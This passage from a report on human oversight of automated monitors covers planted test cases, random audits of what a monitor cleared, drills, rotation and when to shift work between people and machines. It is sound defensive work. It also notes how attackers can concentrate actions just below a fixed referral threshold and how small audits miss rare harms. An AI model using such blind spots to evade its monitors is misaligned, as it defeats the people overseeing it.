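where *A* is the number of added detections, *W* the harmful cases she wrongly released, *R* the false alarms she removed, *S* the harmless cases she wrongly stopped and *N* the number of cases she reviewed. The other letters are the same as in the referral rule: *L* is the loss from a harmful case that goes ahead (5,000), *D* the cost of stopping a harmless one (100) and *c* the cost of a review (20).

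In the test, reviewing the cases the monitor allowed gives a net benefit of 23,200, and reviewing its alerts gives a net loss of 43,000. In ordinary work, reviewing the allowed cases gives a net loss of about 34,000, because there are so many of them and so few are harmful, while reviewing the alerts gives a net benefit of about 1,100. An organisation that applied the test result directly would therefore assign its specialist to the allowed cases when it should assign them to the alerts.

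Even the corrected figures assume she errs at the same rate when harm is rare, but the research on rare targets suggests she would miss a larger share of it. Wrongful releases can also be common, as they were in Yan's experiment.

The organisation can't score decisions about objectives or risk acceptance in this way, but it can check whether the person who decided had the authority and the relevant facts, and whether anyone reviewed an accepted risk before it expired. It can also give the same cases to two authorised people. If they regularly disagree, the organisation probably hasn't settled what the system is for.

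### Planting known cases

An organisation can test how a specialist performs in ordinary work by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was projected. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same idea.

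Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before her score says much about her. They measured this with reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Multiplying the number of test cases by *k* changes a reliability of *r* to

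*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When the average screener found fewer than 90% of the projected threats, about 100 threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Doubling the number of threats raises reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

If 2% of alerts are planted, a specialist who handles 42 alerts a day would need about four months to see 100 planted ones. If three specialists shared those alerts, each would need about a year. Planted alerts can therefore reveal a weak team much sooner than a weak individual.

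The scores also seem to reflect how well screeners find real threats. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners who scored higher on projected threats were more likely to find them. But they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. An organisation should therefore use planted cases to compare people or track changes over time, not to estimate how much real harm gets through.

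Some planted cases are too easy because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images with planted threats. A bomb was easier to find when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. About one image in six had such a flaw, and the researchers estimate that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Familiarity with the stored threats may matter more. The average score at Buser's airport rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to recognise those threats, so an organisation needs to keep replacing its test cases.

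The airport data included no usable false alarm rate, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's experiment. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) avoids this weakness. To test AI systems that review scientific papers, the researchers made four copies of each paper. They left one copy clean to count false alarms, and spread different kinds of errors, graded as subtle, clear or blatant, over the other three. Each of those three had only a few errors, as a real paper might. A hospital could test both the monitor and the specialist in the same way, using recorded patient data.

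A false deterioration planted on a live ward could draw the emergency team away from a real one, so the hospital would have to reveal the test before anyone left the room. Planted cases also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. There is better evidence that they measure performance than that they improve it, since in the breast-screening comparison described earlier, planting cases gave no gain in sensitivity over having two readers.

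### Auditing what the monitor cleared

A random audit of unreferred cases can find dangers that nobody thought to plant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much reviewing such cases can help. It simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, instead of the assumed 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. These results are simulated, however, and ordinary review can cover far more cases than a small audit.

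Suppose an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen clearances and finds nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all clearances is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If more than about 1% of clearances were harmful, an auditor who checked 300 of them would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones.

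Passing the audit is weak assurance when harm is severe. A monitor that clears 10,000 actions a day could let through 100 harmful ones and still pass with a little luck. If each harmful action loses 5,000, that 1% share would cost an average of 50 per cleared action, more than twice the cost of human review. So passing the audit doesn't rule out that a specialist should review every action.

| Harmful share to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at five minutes each |
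|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Above 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

The audit is also a poor way to detect when the monitor gets worse. If the two-stage classifier began to miss ten times as many dangerous actions as in the earlier example, 300 audits would still find none of them 60% of the time.

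All these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every harmful case she sees. If she recognises only half, the upper bound after 300 clean audits is about 2%.

An organisation worried about rare, severe harm can get more from the same hours by auditing some cases more heavily, such as those involving irreversible actions or scoring just below the referral threshold. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that attackers who learn a fixed threshold can concentrate their attacks just below it. Some of the audit should still be random, or attackers could learn its pattern too.

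Following up real outcomes covers every case, including those outside the sample, but some later harms could not have been caught at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women who later had interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 31% of the cases. Counting every later cancer as a miss would have blamed the screeners for the other 69%, in which the radiologists found no visible signs.

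### Practice without the machine, and rotation

Specialists also need to show that they can still work unaided. A hospital could schedule sessions in which doctors judge cases without seeing the monitor's conclusions, while the monitor runs in the background and alerts a colleague if a doctor misses something dangerous. The sessions would give the doctors practice and provide the unaided results needed for the comparison.

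The argument for such drills is stronger than the direct evidence described here. The Polish colonoscopy study did not test whether practice would restore the doctors' unaided performance. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish what happens to skills over time, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital with several teams could provide some of the missing evidence by randomly choosing which teams start drills first and testing every team unaided six months later.

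A drill should resemble the real failure more closely than the Air France pilots' simulator exercise did. It should also include plenty of the ordinary cases that specialists rarely see among their referrals.

Rotation deals with the shorter-term decline during a watch. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study of projected threats in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study didn't compare intervals, so it doesn't show that 20 minutes is the right one.

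An organisation could find a suitable interval for its own staff by comparing their hit rates on planted cases early and late in a session. It would have to combine results from many people, because each person sees too few planted cases in 20 minutes to reveal a decline. Specialists who review referrals at their own pace may need to hand over less often, and each handover duplicates work if the next person has to learn a complicated case from the beginning.

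### When responsibility should move

The results of these checks can justify giving more work to the machine or to people. The organisation should decide beforehand what would justify a change, or it may explain away a bad result.

A hospital can probably move a type of case to the monitor if the specialist catches few problems there that the monitor misses, and her wrongful overrides do more harm than her corrections prevent. A type of case may also be ready to move if she keeps making the same correction for the same reason. For example, if she dismisses every alert from patients with one kind of pump because of a fact in their records, the hospital could add a rule to the monitor that uses that fact. It should first check that the rule would have given the right answers on past cases.

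Specialists should take on more of the work when the monitor misses more planted cases, when an audit finds a serious harm that the monitor cleared, or when the monitor receives many cases unlike those it was built on. A sudden fall in alerts should also prompt a check, because the monitor may have stopped detecting something. If specialists do no better on these cases, the organisation may need to slow or stop the process until it has a better monitor.

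A software update is a reason to repeat the checks even if nothing has gone wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used past mammograms to compare MASAI's version of the screening software with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these harder-to-find cancers would still go to a single radiologist, so a better overall result wouldn't justify removing that radiologist.

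Better accuracy does not justify moving decisions about objectives or risk from people to software. If a hospital lets software apply a standing risk limit, the decision should return to a person when the total risk approaches the yearly limit, when the conditions behind the approval change, or when the patients affected object.

An organisation can start any transfer of work to the machine with a trial period in which people and the machine both make decisions, and compare the results before relying on the machine. It can then reduce human review in steps. MASAI removed the second radiologist from lower-risk examinations and kept the first, so a person could still catch a cancer that the software had scored too low.
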